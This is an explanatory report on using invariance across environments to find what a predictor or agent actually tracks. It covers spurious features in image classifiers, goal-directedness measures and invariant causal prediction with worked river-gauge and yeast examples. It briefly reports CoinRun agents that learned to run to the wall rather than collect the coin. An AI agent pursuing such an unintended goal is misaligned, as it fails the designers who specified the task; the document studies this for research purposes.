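# Finding what a predictor or an agent is really tracking: invariance across multiple environments

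## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Invariance-based methods in statistics and machine learning compare data from several environments and keep the relations that hold in all of them. An environment is a setting in which someone gathers data or an agent acts, such as a country, a season or a set of video-game levels, and each has its own probability distribution. When several features occur together in the data, a system can succeed by relying on any of them, and its success does not show which one it uses. Invariance-based methods address this old problem, which starts to matter when the features no longer occur together.

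### A classifier and a game agent

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier does well on these pictures but fails on cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Judging by background color and judging by the animal's shape give nearly the same answers on the training pictures, so a high score on them doesn't show which rule the classifier learned.

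Something like this happens to real classifiers. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for two photographs of cows on beaches did not include "cow". A few photographs prove little, but their main experiment used images from wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new images from the locations it was trained on and 41.04% of images from other locations, although the mix of species was similar.

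Scenery is probably only part of the reason. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the two error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so a new location still more than doubled the error. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations. A drop in accuracy shows that a classifier relied on something unstable, but not what that was. Researchers still use these pictures to study the problem, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

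The second case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for what it does. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the right-hand wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, formalises the ambiguity by noting that the reward functions "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equal on the training levels, so the best policy for one is also the best policy for the other. Two goals are coextensive when the same behaviour is best for both in every environment seen so far.

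In both cases, we want to identify the target, which is the feature a predictor should rely on or the outcome an agent pursues. The two rules for cows give different answers on a minority of the training pictures, while the two goals in CoinRun always coincide in training. This difference matters later.

### A causal graph with three variables

Take a river. Rainfall upstream (X₁) raises the water level (Y), and the water level moves a gauge (X₂). The causal graph is X₁ → Y → X₂. Suppose someone wants to predict the level from the other two variables, which makes Y the response. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, writes a system of this form as three structural equations:

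X₁ ← noise

Y ← X₁ + noise

X₂ ← β·Y + noise

Each noise term is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every quantity is a deviation from its average, in arbitrary units. The arrow means assignment, as in a computer program, so running the three lines from top to bottom produces one data point. The parents of a variable are the variables, other than noise, on the right side of its equation. The parents of the response are its causal predictors, and here the only one is X₁. A descendant of the response is a variable that the response affects, directly or through other variables, as the level affects the gauge.

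An intervention changes the mechanism that produces a variable. It may fix the variable's value (the gauge sticks), alter its noise (a cheaper gauge replaces the old one) or alter its dependence on other variables (a technician recalibrates the gauge, which changes β). A shift is any resulting difference in distribution between two environments. A wet season also produces a shift, by acting on X₁.

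Arjovsky's training data come from two environments, one with β = 10 and one with β = 20. The ordinary way to train a predictor is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the data and minimizes the average error. With unlimited data, least squares on the pool gives rainfall a weight of about 0.18 and the gauge a weight of about 0.054, for an average squared error of 0.18. Rainfall alone would give an error of 1, so using the gauge improves predictions on the training data. But if someone wires the gauge backwards, so that β = −200 (one of Arjovsky's test cases), the pooled predictor's error rises to about 277, while the error from rainfall alone is still 1.

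The analyst could have seen the problem in the training data by keeping the two environments apart. A regression of the level on the gauge has a slope of about 0.100 in one environment and 0.050 in the other, while the slope for rainfall is 1 in both. This report calls a feature spurious if its relation to the response changes between environments, as the gauge's does. Pooling the environments hides that change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the examples so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discarded information about which features are stable across writers.

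### Why the response's mechanism can stay fixed

Recalibrating the gauge changes the third equation but not the second. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, turns this observation into a short proof. Assume that a change of environment does not act directly on Y and changes neither the equation for Y nor the distribution of its noise. The conditional distribution of Y given its parents depends only on that equation and that noise distribution, so it is the same in every environment. The parents therefore form an invariant set, which is a set of variables given which Y has the same conditional distribution in every environment.

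The proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption. If engineers dredge the river bed, the second equation changes, and the forecast from rainfall goes wrong along with the other forecasts. Milder violations do less damage. If the noise in Y varies between environments, as Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues allow, the average level for a given rainfall stays the same but the spread around it changes.

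The cow example fits the graph only loosely. Pasture goes with the label "cow" because of where people photograph cows, not because it is an effect of the label. The argument for a fixed mechanism still applies, with the mechanism being how people label the pictures. Arjovsky reasons that if annotators apply the label in the same way to pictures from Britain and from Goa, where more of the cows are on beaches, the probability of the label given the whole picture stays the same, however much the pictures differ.

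### From autonomy to modularity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Economists raised the question of which equations still hold when others change. Haavelmo (1944), in the chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, called this property of an equation its autonomy, a term taken from the economist Ragnar Frisch. In Haavelmo's example, one could very accurately chart a car's top speed against pressure on the throttle on a flat, dry road, but the chart might fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction would still hold. The chart has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. Formally, Haavelmo replaces one equation in a system. The other equations still hold by definition, but formulas derived by solving the whole system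 will generally no longer hold.

Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns the changes that might happen, from how long it has lasted, which depends on the changes that did happen. The throttle chart could hold for years if nobody touched the engine. This distinction applies to every method that compares environments, so stability across five environments is evidence about the kinds of change those five contain, and weak evidence about any other kind. Frisch was more pessimistic. Cartwright, in *A Case Study in Realism*, recounts his view that economists, who cannot run controlled experiments, see only what happens when all the equations hold at once, and could recover the separate equations from such data only by luck.

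Haavelmo also took the step from autonomy to intervention. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo's 1943 paper with the procedure that causal inference now uses. To predict the effect of a policy that holds income constant, one modifies the equation that determines income and leaves the other equations unchanged. In 1960, Strotz and Wold proposed deleting the equation altogether, which in a graph means erasing the arrows that point into the variable it determines.

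A causal system is modular if one can change any one of its equations without disturbing the others, and Cartwright denies that every causal system is modular. In a 2007 book, Cartwright gave the example of a carburettor whose chamber geometry enters several of the equations that describe it, so an engineer who redesigns the chamber to change one equation changes the others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answered that an intervention replaces an equation and need not change its parameters. If someone catches one of two falling objects, gravity still acts on the other, and if an engineer fits a flow regulator, the gas flow is fixed without any change to the chamber. Pearl also argued that changing an equation on paper is legitimate whether or not anyone can make the matching physical change.

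That seems a good answer if the aim is to define a causal effect, but it is less helpful to someone who must work with whatever environments are available. If the chamber's geometry differs between them, the equation for the response may differ too, in which case Bühlmann's assumption fails however one defines an intervention.

### Identifiability, data and computation

Something is identifiable if the available distributions would determine it uniquely, given unlimited data from each. *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* credits Haavelmo with separating the question of whether a causal quantity is identifiable from the question of how to define it. A quantity can be clearly defined even when the data cannot determine it.

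In the river example, suppose the only environment is the one with β = 10. In the reversed graph, X₂ → Y → X₁, the gauge drives the river and the river drives the rain. If Y is 0.0995·X₂ plus noise and X₁ is 0.5·Y plus noise, then with suitable noise variances this absurd system produces exactly the same joint distribution as the true one. More readings from this environment would fit both graphs equally well, even though the causal predictor of Y is X₁ in the true graph and X₂ in the reversed one.

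The environment with β = 20 rules out the reversed graph if we assume that the mechanism of the response, the river, is fixed, because in that graph the river's equation would have to change. A third graph, in which the river drives both the rain and the gauge, survives because there too only the gauge's equation changes. Any number of further recalibrations of the gauge would leave this graph in place, but a wet season would rule it out, because the river's distribution would change with the rain, which would not happen if rain were only an effect of the river. The two kinds of shift together are enough to identify the correct graph, provided no hidden variable affects both the river and the other variables. Bühlmann notes that stronger assumptions, such as nonlinear relations or noise that is not normally distributed, can sometimes replace additional environments.

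Having too little data is a separate problem, and Arjovsky argues that it is the one the cow classifier has. Suppose green backgrounds accompany 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another, while cow shape accompanies all of them. With unlimited pictures from either environment, and a model flexible enough to capture shape, ERM would learn to use shape because it predicts the label better. But real training sets are small relative to the models, and a network with more parameters than examples can reach zero training error in many ways. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find a simple one, and the texture of grass takes less capacity to fit than the outline of a cow. More pictures, including enough cows away from grass, would in principle fix the classifier, whereas no number of extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall would separate the two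 goals.

Computing power is a third constraint. A direct search for invariant sets tests every subset of the candidate variables, and 20 candidates already have more than a million subsets. One of Bühlmann's examples, on the flowering time of a plant, has 21,326 genes as candidates, and the number of subsets has more than 6,400 digits. Shortcuts exist, but in the worst case the algorithm Bühlmann describes must still go through every subset, and the practical advice is to screen out most variables first by ordinary regression. The search can therefore require too much computation even when the answer is identifiable and data are ample. Arjovsky asks, without answering, whether giving ERM more examples is like applying more computing power to a problem that better assumptions would make easy.

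### Three tasks

People use comparisons between environments for three purposes, and success at one does not bring success at the others.

Finding the causes of a response is a question about the world. Rain drives the river whether or not anyone trains a model.

Training a system to use the intended feature is a different problem. Developers can know that a cow is defined by its shape and still end up with a classifier that relies on the grass. They also start from pixels, so they have no ready list of candidate variables to test. The system has to compute its own representation, which is the set of features it uses to make its final prediction.

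Finding out what an existing agent pursues is a different problem. In CoinRun, the experimenter knows what causes reward, because the program rewards only the coin, but doesn't know which goal the agent pursues. Finding out requires a distinguishing environment, one in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. One such environment may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that runs past a moved coin might be heading right or heading for a tall wall that faces left, and they needed further experiments to tell these apart.

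What follows first defines what it means for a system to pursue a target, then takes up the three tasks in this order.

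## Saying what counts as pursuing a target: persistence and plasticity

On the most common account of goal pursuit, a system pursues an outcome if its behaviour shows persistence and plasticity in reaching it. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to reach the outcome from many starting points or by many routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a torpedo homing in on a ship. The noise of passing whales may draw it off course, but it turns back toward the ship, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. The account does not require the system to have a desire or a mental picture of the goal, so it applies to bacteria and game agents as well as to people.

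### From Sommerhoff to Nagel

The biologist E. S. Russell put the idea informally when he wrote that, in goal-directed activity, "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it." The line is from a list of rules that The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces.

Gerd Sommerhoff made this precise in *Analytical Biology* (1950) with the concept of directive correlation. Suppose an outdoor thermometer controls the boiler in a house. A cold night increases both the heat that escapes through the walls and, through the thermometer, the boiler's output. The house stays at 20 degrees Celsius only if the output matches the loss. Sommerhoff would call the output and the loss directively correlated with respect to that outcome, because both depend on an earlier condition, the outdoor temperature, and they would have matched at any outdoor temperature within some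 range. Establishing this requires either observations from several environments or knowledge of the machinery, since a boiler that keeps the house warm on one cold night might run at the same rate every night.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite defined plasticity in terms of the variancy, the set of circumstances in which a system would reach the goal. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. One can work out the variancy from physical laws, or extrapolate from the circumstances in which the system has reached the goal. Someone who watches a CoinRun agent collect the coin on a thousand levels and expects the same on the next level is extrapolating. This can fail if the coin was beside the wall on all thousand levels, as the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained show.

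Ernest Nagel used both persistence and plasticity in the lectures *Teleology Revisited* (1977). Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* summarizes Nagel as calling behaviour plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to events that threaten to prevent the goal. Nagel tried to explain these properties by how the parts of a system compensate for one another. In mammals, for example, the blood stays at about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

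### A thermostat and an open window

These definitions share a form. A system pursues an outcome over a range D of perturbations if, for every perturbation d in D, the outcome moves much less than it would if the system did not respond, and the system achieves this by doing different things for different perturbations. The comparison with an unresponsive system is necessary because a boulder also stays where it is in a wind. The wind would not have moved it anyway, so its staying put is not evidence of pursuit.

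A thermostat turns up a room's heater in proportion to any shortfall in temperature. Opening a window would cool the room by 8 degrees if the heater stayed as it was, but with the thermostat working, the room cools by only 0.4 degrees. The ratio of these two drops, 20, measures how strongly the thermostat opposes the disturbance.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, gives the equations behind such a ratio. Let e be the change in temperature, w the change in the heater's output and h the effect that the disturbance would have by itself. Then

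w = U·e

e = V·w + h

The first equation describes the thermostat and the second the room. Substituting one into the other gives e = h/(1 − UV). The product UV is the loop gain, and it is negative when the system opposes disturbances. Suppose the thermostat adds 950 watts for each degree of shortfall (U = −950) and each extra watt warms the room by 0.02 degrees (V = 0.02). The loop gain is then −19, so the disturbance has a twentieth of its uncontrolled effect. The heater adds 380 watts, which warm the room by 7.6 of the 8 degrees. (This ignores the fact that an open window also makes each watt less effective.)

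Powers also estimated the loop gain for people who used a stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down at random. The gain was typically at least 30 in size, so at most about 3% of each disturbance was left uncorrected.

The open window cools the room and the sensor together, so it does not show which temperature the thermostat controls. A small lamp placed against the sensor can separate the two. Without the thermostat, the lamp would warm the sensor by 8 degrees and leave the rest of the room unchanged. With the thermostat, by the same equation, the sensor ends up only 0.4 degrees too warm. The heater, if it was running high enough to begin with, cuts its output by 380 watts, and the room cools by 7.6 degrees. The thermostat therefore controls the sensor's temperature, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two move together.

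A single lamp shows this because it changes one candidate target without changing the other, which no number of open windows, draughts or cold nights would do. Powers concludes that designers of engineered systems have to shield the sensor from every influence except the quantity the user cares about.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers turned this reasoning into a general procedure, which Gary Cziko describes in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*. The experimenter guesses which variable a system controls, disturbs that variable, and checks whether the system's actions oppose the disturbance. If the variable moves as freely as it would without opposition, the guess was wrong.

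In Cziko's example, Mr. Smith is walking down the street. He may be getting exercise, breaking in new shoes or going to buy a newspaper, and he is certainly wearing out his soles. If he wants exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he wants a newspaper, he should turn round when he hears that the corner shop has sold out but a vending machine in the other direction has not. A single result is weak evidence, since he might refuse the lift because he distrusts the driver. We can be more confident if we disturb the same variable in several unrelated ways and he compensates each time.

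Powers's analysis of a rat that presses a lever for food makes numerical predictions. Suppose the apparatus delivers one pellet for every n presses, and the rat keeps its supply at r pellets a minute. It must then press n·r times a minute, so it presses faster when each pellet requires more presses. If the experimenter also drops free pellets into the dish at a rate of f a minute, the rat should press n·(r − f) times a minute, and stop when f reaches r. With n = 10 and r = 2, that means 20 presses a minute without free food, 15 with one free pellet every two minutes, and none with two free pellets a minute. Powers notes that animals do stop pressing at about the predicted point. Their food supply stays steady while their pressing varies, which is evidence that they control the food supply and press only as a means of doing so.

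Observing which stimuli go with which actions is a poor substitute for disturbing the system. A bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a bug, and the angle of the head matches the angle of the bug almost exactly. Powers points out that geometry dictates this match if the bird is keeping the bug's image still on its retina. Any animal that controls the image well would show the same match, whatever its nerves are like, so the match should not be treated as a law of the bird's nervous system.

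### Constant outcomes and constant mechanisms

Causal invariance is a different kind of constancy from the kind that suggests a goal. In the river example, the distribution of the water level given the rainfall is the same in every season, although the level itself rises and falls. Someone looking for causes wants a constant conditional distribution like this one. If a dam operator then keeps the level nearly constant by releasing more water when it rains, the amount released varies a great deal. Someone looking for a goal wants a steady outcome like this, maintained by varying means.

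Good control can hide the effect of a cause. Suppose the river's level equals rainfall minus release plus noise, and the operator releases 95% of any extra rain. Regressing the level on rainfall now gives a slope of 0.05, down from 1 before the dam, although rain still fills the river as before. Rainfall alone is therefore no longer an invariant set, but rainfall and release together are.

The two searches also work under different shifts. Secretly pumping water out of the river acts directly on the response, which spoils the search for causes, but it is a good way to test whether the operator is holding the level steady.

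### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned the two properties into numbers. They divide a system's path into moves and count those that bring it closer to the goal. If G of N moves do so, and a randomly moving entity would make a proportion R of such moves, then persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 for a system that always approaches the goal. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a straight line fitted to the length of each path plotted against its starting distance from the goal. A system that goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1, so its plasticity is 1.

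Lee and McShea applied both measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, recording each bacterium's position every half second in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily toward one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs, which are longer when the concentration is rising, and turn in random directions between runs. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went toward the attractant, giving a persistence of about 0.045. This is small, but the values were similar along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for one choice of finishing line and 0.50 for another.

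The second subject, a person, searched with one fingertip along the lines of a grid for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 runs, the person began to feel the heat, on average, about four grid units (10 centimetres) from the source. Persistence was 0.39 to 0.48 within that distance and 0.09 to 0.26 from there out to 12 units. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps to the search.

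Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity and the person did the reverse. The dependence on distance supports the claim about degrees. Comparing the bacteria with the person gives weaker support for independence, and Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different. The grid forced the person to take detours that count against plasticity, while the figures for the bacteria include only bacteria that reached the finishing line during the recording, which favours short paths. Their thought experiment is more convincing. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, gaining a little with almost every step, has high persistence and low plasticity, while someone who mostly dawdles but occasionally dashes straight for the goal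 has the opposite profile.

Two features limit what these measures can reveal about an unknown goal. First, the formula for persistence counts any tendency to approach the goal as persistence, so it requires no disturbance, and nobody pushed the bacteria off course. Second, the experimenter must know where the goal is before counting moves. One could compute P for several candidate goals and compare the scores, but two candidates in the same place would get the same score.

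### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl shows both persistence and plasticity. It rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back after a push. Nobody thinks it has a goal, yet Bedau argues that no technical condition excludes the marble while keeping the genuine cases. Nagel proposed that a goal-directed system must depend on variables that can change independently of one another. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent restoring forces still admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not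 to each other. Nagel later required that the structure of the system, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and response. The marble meets that condition too, since smashing the bowl would destroy the balance.

Bedau argues that the marble has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would serve a goal without any change in its physics.

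This is a good objection to persistence and plasticity as a definition of having a goal. It matters less if we want to know which outcome a system will keep producing, because "the bottom of the bowl" is the right answer for the marble. Bedau also objects that the account would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. For a trained agent, that seems to be an advantage. The CoinRun agent benefits nobody by running past the coin to the wall, but the aim is to discover that it heads there.

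Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley, like the marble, qualifies, but only weakly, because it withstands few kinds of change. It returns after a push, but if someone replaces it with a cube, the cube stays where it is. A system that also includes a robot working to get the object to the bottom can cope with the cube as well. On this view, the marble and the woodpecker differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome, which an experimenter can measure without deciding what is good for either of them.

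### Absent goals and several goals at once

Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). The first is that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, although no signal from these objects could have guided them and no seeker ever reached them from any starting point. The second is that a cat crouching at a mouse-hole might, in suitable circumstances, catch a mouse or be given a bowl of cream by its owner, so plasticity alone does not show that the cat is there for the mouse.

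Powers's model partly explains how a system can pursue something that does not exist. The system compares what it senses with an internal reference signal, which can exist even when the object does not. Someone can therefore search for a nonexistent Grail, but an observer cannot measure how close the seeker is to it. The observer could still intervene by planting a convincing fake and seeing whether the search stops. If it does, the observer learns what the seeker accepts as the Grail, which may be less than what the seeker would claim to want.

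The cat is an easier case because the experimenter can put the cream at the other end of the room. This kind of test can distinguish Scheffler's pair of goals, though no feasible version of it can distinguish some other pairs.

### The choice of perturbations

Whether a system passes depends on the range of perturbations. If the heater in the earlier example had only 200 watts to spare, the open window would cool the room by 4 degrees instead of 0.4, and the ratio would fall from 20 to 2. A system's target can also change. Cziko points out that people at the start of a fever shiver although they are already warmer than normal, because their bodies are regulating toward a higher temperature. The body would fail a test of whether it returns to 37 degrees, even though it is regulating its temperature the whole time.

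Nagel worried that goal-directedness might be relative in a deeper sense. Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel recalls that before Newton even falling bodies and rising smoke seemed goal-directed, and calls it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed processes and others always has an identifiable objective basis. Whether smoke really has a goal may well depend on one's perspective. But once we specify an outcome and a range of perturbations, we can measure whether the system restores that outcome over that range. A claim that a system pursues something should therefore include the range, for the same reason that Haavelmo wanted economists to ask under which changes an equation would still hold.

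### Mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues argue in *Mistakes in action* (2025) that accounts based on persistence and plasticity omit the essential point that goal-directed actions can go wrong. Blood should clot at a wound, but it sometimes fails to, and it sometimes clots inside a healthy artery. Hill and colleagues trace such errors to what they call markers. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, cannot detect injury itself. They evolved to respond to a marker of it, a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that they normally meet when a vessel is damaged. They can therefore respond to the sequence when there is no injury.

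The bacteria in Lee and McShea's data are a similar case. They swam toward a chemical they cannot metabolize. An experimenter who tested only for persistence would conclude, correctly, that they pursue the attractant, and might add that they do not pursue food. Hill and colleagues would describe the same behaviour as a food-seeking system making a mistake about a marker. Both descriptions fit the bacteria's paths equally well, but they judge the behaviour by different standards, and the standard has to come from something other than the paths.

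Hill and colleagues base the goals of living things on survival needs such as nutrition and defence against infection. Barandiaran and Rama's organismic alternative also starts from the whole organism rather than the shape of its path. If goals require an organism that maintains itself, thermostats and game agents have no goals of their own. People can still judge such a system by the purpose they built it for. A perturbation test can show that the CoinRun agent runs to the wall, but calling this a mistake requires knowing that its designers wanted it to get the coin.

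## Testing which variables are causes: invariant causal prediction

The causal predictors of a response form an invariant set as long as changing the environment does not alter the mechanism that produces the response. Haavelmo knew this in the 1940s, but Bühlmann notes that statisticians only recently began to reason in the other direction, from invariance to causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned that reasoning into a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). The main difficulty is that several sets can be invariant at once, and some of them contain variables that are not causes. ICP therefore reports only the variables that appear in every apparently invariant set.

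### The procedure and its guarantee

The analyst needs data on the response and on a list of candidate predictors, sorted by environment, but does not need to know what differs between the environments. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the candidates, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that S is invariant. The test should reject a truly invariant set with probability at most α, which is often 0.05.
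2. Discard the subsets that the test rejects.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

The empty set is invariant if the response has the same distribution in every environment. If the empty set passes the test, ICP returns no variables, because it returns only those that belong to every set that passes.

The output contains a non-cause with probability at most α. To prove this, let S* be the set of causal predictors.

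- S* is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α.
- If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets that step 3 intersects, so every variable in the output belongs to S*.

Researchers who run thousands of tests normally have to use a stricter threshold for each one. ICP needs no such correction, because its guarantee only requires that the test of S* not wrongly reject it. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (Li and Goeman, 2026) expresses this by giving each variable a p-value equal to the largest p-value among all the subsets that omit it. ICP reports the variables whose p-value is at most α.

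Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models. If a set of variables is invariant, regressing the response on it gives the same coefficients and the same residual variance in every environment. A residual is the difference between the actual and predicted values. Both tests check for violations of this invariance.

The first test takes each environment e in turn, fits a regression to the data from all the others, and uses it to predict the response in e. Let D be the vector of the n prediction errors in e, Σ the covariance matrix that D should have if the noise variance were 1, and s² the noise variance estimated from the other environments. If the set is invariant and the noise is normal, the quantity

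DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (s²·n)

follows a known distribution, an F distribution, so an unusually large value is evidence against invariance. The test rejects the set if the p-value in any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

The second test fits one regression to the pooled data. It compares the residuals in each environment with those in all the other environments, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. This is faster but only approximate, because it ignores the sampling error in the coefficients. It also extends more easily to yes-or-no responses and curved relations. The guarantee depends on the test's actual error rate being no higher than its stated rate, which is harder to ensure in those cases.

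ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. For each surviving subset, the analyst computes ordinary intervals at level 1 − α, setting the coefficient of any variable outside the subset to 0. The final interval for a variable is the union of its intervals over all surviving subsets. These intervals cover all the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α, because coverage can fail only if the test rejects S* or the intervals computed for S* miss a true coefficient, and each of these has probability at most α.

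### A worked example with three environments

In the river example, suppose rainfall X₁ has variance v, water level Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and gauge reading X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance w. Environment A is an ordinary season with v = 1 and w = 1. Environment B has more variable rain (v = 4), and environment C has a noisier gauge (w = 4). With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

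| Predictors of Y | A (v = 1, w = 1) | B (v = 4, w = 1) | C (v = 1, w = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | residual variance 2 |
| X₁ | slope 1; residual variance 1 | slope 1; residual variance 1 | slope 1; residual variance 1 |
| X₂ | slope 0.67; residual variance 0.67 | slope 0.83; residual variance 0.83 | slope 0.33; residual variance 1.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ | slopes 0.5 and 0.5; residual variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5; residual variance 0.5 | slopes 0.8 and 0.2; residual variance 0.8 |

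With environments A and B, the sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and their intersection is {X₁}, which is the right answer. With A and C, {X₁} passes, but the empty set also passes because a worse gauge does not change the river, so the output is empty. With B and C, or with all three environments, only {X₁} passes, so the output is {X₁}.

Someone who had data from only A and B and wanted to predict the water level might prefer {X₁, X₂} to {X₁}, because it is just as stable across the two environments and has half the residual variance (0.5 against 1). But {X₁, X₂} includes the gauge, which is an effect of the water level, and it is no longer stable in C. The predictor 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ has an average squared error of (1 + w)/4, which is 1.25 in C and grows without limit as the gauge gets less accurate. The error from rainfall alone stays at 1. Bühlmann makes the general point that the causal coefficients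 minimize the worst-case squared error over all environments, however extreme, that leave the response's mechanism unchanged.

The confidence intervals show the same ambiguity. With A and B, the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0 in one surviving set, and both are 0.5 in the other. With enough data, the union of the intervals for X₁ excludes 0, but the union for X₂ always includes it.

Small samples can make ICP's output shorter. If there are too few data to distinguish a slope of 0.67 from one of 0.83, ICP with A and B also fails to reject {X₂}. {X₁} and {X₂} share no variables, so the output is empty. Failing to reject a set can make ICP miss a cause, but it cannot add a false one to the output.

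### Simulations

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with several other methods on simulated data. They drew 100 settings at random, each with its own linear model, and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Every data set had one block without interventions and one with them. They ran ICP without specifying which variables the interventions affected.

ICP named a false cause in at most about 5% of data sets, as intended. Each of the other methods had an error rate of at least 40% in some settings. They included ordinary regression, which is not designed to find causes, and three methods that are: greedy equivalence search (GES), a version of GES for data with interventions (GIES), and LiNGAM, which relies on noise that is not normally distributed.

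In 54 of the 100 simulation settings, LiNGAM recovered the exact set of causes more often than any other method. ICP did best in 23 settings, GIES (when told where the interventions were) in 14 and GES in 3. A researcher who will spend money on every cause a method names has good reason to choose ICP, but LiNGAM was better at guessing the complete list in these simulations, even though no theory justifies its use on data with interventions.

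### Yeast genes

The main test on real data used measurements of gene activity in yeast, covering 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary (wild-type) samples and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the wild-type samples as one environment and the deletion strains as another. They took each gene in turn as the response, with the other genes as candidate causes.

The deletion strains also provided a way to check ICP's predictions. If ICP identifies gene 5954 as a cause of gene 4710, one can check whether the activity of gene 4710 changed in the strain without gene 5954. To keep this check independent, Peters and colleagues split the deletions into three groups. To test whether a gene was a cause, they ran ICP without the group containing that gene's deletion. They also left out any deletion of the response gene, which would have violated the assumption that no environment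 acts on the response. They counted a prediction as confirmed if, in the strain without the predicted cause, the response gene's activity fell in the top or bottom 1% of its wild-type distribution.

ICP made eight predictions that could be checked against the data, and six were confirmed. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time, and fewer than one in a thousand sets of eight would contain more than four correct guesses. Each rival method got one or two of its eight strongest predictions right.

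This is good evidence that the method can work on messy data, because Peters and colleagues think the data probably violate its assumptions, such as linearity and the absence of hidden common causes. However, the analysis made only eight checkable predictions from 6,170 responses, partly because it used a strict significance level and kept only the cases where ICP named a single gene. The results also depend on the settings. The analysis discarded a response unless at least one subset fitted it with a p-value above 0.1. When Peters and colleagues lowered this cutoff to 0.01, the faster test made 21 predictions, of which 9 were correct. The check also cannot distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, since deleting a gene affects everything downstream of it.

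### Environments from ordinary data

An analyst without experiments can create environments by splitting one data set, as long as the splitting variable is not a descendant of the response. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American high-school pupils. The response was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree, and the two environments were pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. Of the 8,192 subsets of the 13 candidate predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test at α = 0.1. All of them contained the pupil's test score, which had a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree, which had a negative one. Both results are plausible, but they can't be checked the way the yeast predictions can.

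### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the probability of making any false claim about the causes of one response. It does not ensure that ICP will find all the causes, or any of them, since a procedure that always returned nothing would also satisfy it.

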